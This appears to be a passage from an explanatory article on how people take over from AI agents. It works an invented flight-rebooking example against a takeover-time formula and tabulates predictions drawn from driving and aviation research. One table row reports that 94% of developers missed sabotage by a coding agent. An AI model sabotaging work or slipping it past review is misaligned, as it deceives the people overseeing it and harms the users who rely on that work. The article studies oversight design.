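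*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. Users whose agents stop and wait may cope better. But if two agents need help at once, one has to wait, and its task may have a deadline.

### A cancelled flight and a 20-minute hold

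In an invented example, a user asks an agent to move a trip to the next day. The agent cancels the old flight and gets the airline to hold a new fare for 20 minutes. It then reaches a page that requires passport details and payment, which it isn't allowed to enter, so it asks the user for help. The payment page doesn't show that the old flight has been canceled.

This agent has a real deadline, so the formula from Liang and colleagues applies. The time budget, here 20 minutes, is the takeover time plus the buffer. The takeover time includes noticing the alert and catching up, and the buffer is the time left to finish the booking. If the user needs 5 minutes to catch up and 4 minutes to enter the details and pay, they have 20 − 5 − 4 = 11 minutes to notice the alert.

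Suppose ten such alerts reached the user after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 40 minutes, an average of 8.3 minutes. Adding 5 minutes for catching up gives an average takeover time of 13.3 minutes. This leaves a buffer of 6.7 minutes, more than the 4 needed, so the hold is long enough on average. The user would still be too late on two of the ten occasions, those with delays of 15 and 40 minutes, and would have neither the old flight nor the new one.

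The table compares three changes to the agent's design.

| Design | User must notice within | Bookings completed | If the user is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 11 minutes | 8 of 10 | No flight |
| Briefing that cuts catching up to 2 minutes | 14 minutes | 8 of 10 | No flight |
| Alert sent 10 minutes before the hold begins | 21 minutes | 9 of 10 | No flight |
| Old flight kept until the user has paid | 11 minutes | 8 of 10 | Old flight still booked |

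The briefing saves 3 minutes but doesn't prevent the loss of any of these bookings, because both late responses came from not noticing the alert. Its main benefit is telling the user about the cancellation. A user who thinks the old flight still exists might decide the new fare is too high and let the hold expire.

The early alert saves one more booking, because the user can catch up before the 20 minutes begin. Keeping the old flight saves none, but it makes a late response much less harmful, as the minimum risk manoeuvre does in a Level 3 car. Some airlines might not let the traveller hold both flights, or might charge for both until they refund one. In those cases, the agent should ask before it cancels anything.

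Lengthening the hold might help less than expected, because drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. A user who reads "20 minutes" may likewise decide to finish a phone call first. The alert should therefore give the consequence as well as the deadline: "Your old flight is cancelled. Pay by 14:20 to keep the new one."

The formula does not apply when an agent can wait indefinitely. The user then needs enough information to continue correctly, and a late response only causes a delay.

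### Eight predictions for agent users

The confidence levels below are judgements. "High" means research on driving or other automation supports the prediction and direct studies of people using agents agree with it. "Medium" means the mechanism is plausible but the evidence from agent users is indirect or missing. "Low" means the evidence is mixed or nobody has measured the effect over the relevant period.

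| Result from driving or aviation | Expected result for agent users | Evidence so far | Confidence | Design it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% of drivers who had to act hit an object, despite reminders to watch the road | Users will miss serious mistakes, even in work they are supposed to check | 94% of developers missed sabotage by a coding agent | High | Independent checks, and a stable stopping point before actions that are hard to undo |
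| With no deadline, drivers took from 2 to 26 seconds to respond | Response times will vary widely, and some users will respond very late | Users switch to other work, and some miss the end of a run | Medium | Early notice that states any deadline and its consequence |
| Drivers steer before they have a full picture of the traffic | Users will start with gaps in their knowledge, and need minutes to fill them on complex tasks | Students who used an agent answered fewer questions about their own code correctly (67% against 84%). Nobody has reliably measured how long people take to catch up | High for the gaps, medium for the minutes | A short briefing on the goal, the changes and the reason for stopping |
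| When requests combined a picture with vibration, drivers who learned where the danger was drove more smoothly than those who got a plain alert | Informative alerts will lead to better next steps than "Check your task" | Summaries saved AI agents 30% to 46% of their steps when they took over from each other. The benefit to people is untested | Medium | A short briefing in the alert, with links to the evidence |
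| Staged requests before motorway exits helped drivers respond faster and better prepared | Notice before a deadline starts will let more users act in time | No direct test | Medium | Early notice, followed by a second alert when the user must act |
| Some drivers touched a control, then did nothing more and crashed | A click on "Take over task" will be a poor sign that the user is in control | No direct test | Medium | A stable stopping point that lasts until the user finishes the step or hands it back |
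| Drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after a takeover | Users will make more mistakes just after stepping in, especially on half-finished work | Mixed. Students extended an agent's code about as well as others extended their own, because better starting code offset weaker understanding | Low | A stable stopping point with no half-finished changes |
| Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew approaches less accurately by hand. Evidence on drivers is almost absent | People who delegate for months will lose skill, and beginners may never acquire it | New programmers learned less with AI help. No study has followed experienced users for months | Low for lost skill, medium for missed learning | Regular practice without the agent |
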